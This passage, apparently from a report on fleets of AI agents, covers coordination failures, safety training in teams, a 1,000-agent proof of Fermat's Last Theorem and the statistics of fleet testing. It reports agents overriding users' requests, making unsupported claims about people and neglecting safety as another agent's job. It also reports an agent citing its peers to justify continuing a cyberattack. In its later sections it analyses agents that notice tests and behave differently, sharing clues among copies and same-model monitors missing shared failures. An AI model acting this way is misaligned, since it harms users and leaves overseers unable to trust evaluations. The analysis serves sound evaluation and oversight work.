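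Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of agents, each serving one user, with a single agent that served all the users. They tested both in four environments, including a shared computing budget and a group food order. The separate agents produced worse results for the group in every environment. Depending on the model and the task, they stalled as the team grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. The single agent handled the same kinds of requests better, which suggests that the problem was coordination.

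The remedies depended on the task. A team leader and clear priorities helped when agents shared a budget. For group food orders, stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped, and it fixed more of the failed orders than simply running them again. Any test of a remedy needs such a comparison because some failures disappear by chance on a second attempt.

Safety training can also be less effective in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks that included software for detecting sepsis and a news recommender. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as another agent's responsibility. The gap between single agents and teams was not consistently smaller for more capable models. Having the agents criticise one another's work did not reliably help,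 but putting one agent in charge of safety did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

Agents can also use other agents' behaviour to excuse their own. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a real incident in which an agent reasoned that it should continue a cyberattack and cited its peers' actions as justification. A copy tested alone would have had no peers to cite, so it could have passed.

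Large fleets can work well on suitable tasks. In the November 2026 experiment that Martin describes, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent assigned work to the other 999, and all of them used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. In an earlier project on the same theorem, agents lost track of what was done until they moved to a platform that recorded it for them.

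The team also ran into a limit that a single copy would not reach. When they put about 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, storage or processing power. Giving each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine avoided this.

The result is strong evidence that the proof is correct, because a conventional program that does not share the language model's blind spots checked every step. It is much weaker evidence about how reliably such fleets succeed. The agents worked 28,700 hours in total, but this was a single fleet run, and one success in one attempt shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 5%. The agents also started with 47 lemmas from the earlier project, so the run does not show how a fleet would perform without them.

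### When agents suspect a test

A statistical bound from a test applies to deployment only if the fleet behaves the same way in both. A language model may detect signs that its situation is artificial, such as invented customer names or a task that seems designed to elicit misbehavior. If it then behaves more carefully, the test results may be a poor guide to how the fleet acts when it detects no such signs.

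Suppose that in 27 of 30 runs without a failure, the agents mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. Only the other three runs provide evidence about unsuspecting agents. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is 63% from those three runs, compared with 9.5% from all 30. Even the 63% bound may be too low, because agents can suspect a test without writing it down.

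Adding more copies does not help. Identical copies that receive the same clue are likely to draw the same conclusion, and if only one notices the clue, it can tell the others. A fleet of 1,000 also has more chances to find a clue than a single copy does.

Testers can make a test more realistic by using tasks recorded in deployment, with the same tools and prompts. Anthropic based its experiment with conflicting instructions on behaviour it had seen in real use, which makes the result more relevant to deployment. But even with a realistic task, testers can't be sure the agents believed the situation was real.

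A test may also overstate how often a deployed fleet fails together if every copy receives an identical prompt. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all run the same model.

An operator can avoid some of these problems by recording failures in the deployed fleet, starting with work where a failure would do little damage. These records reflect real conditions, but they include only the failures that someone notices. If a copy of the same model monitors the fleet, it may miss the failures that the agents are most likely to share.
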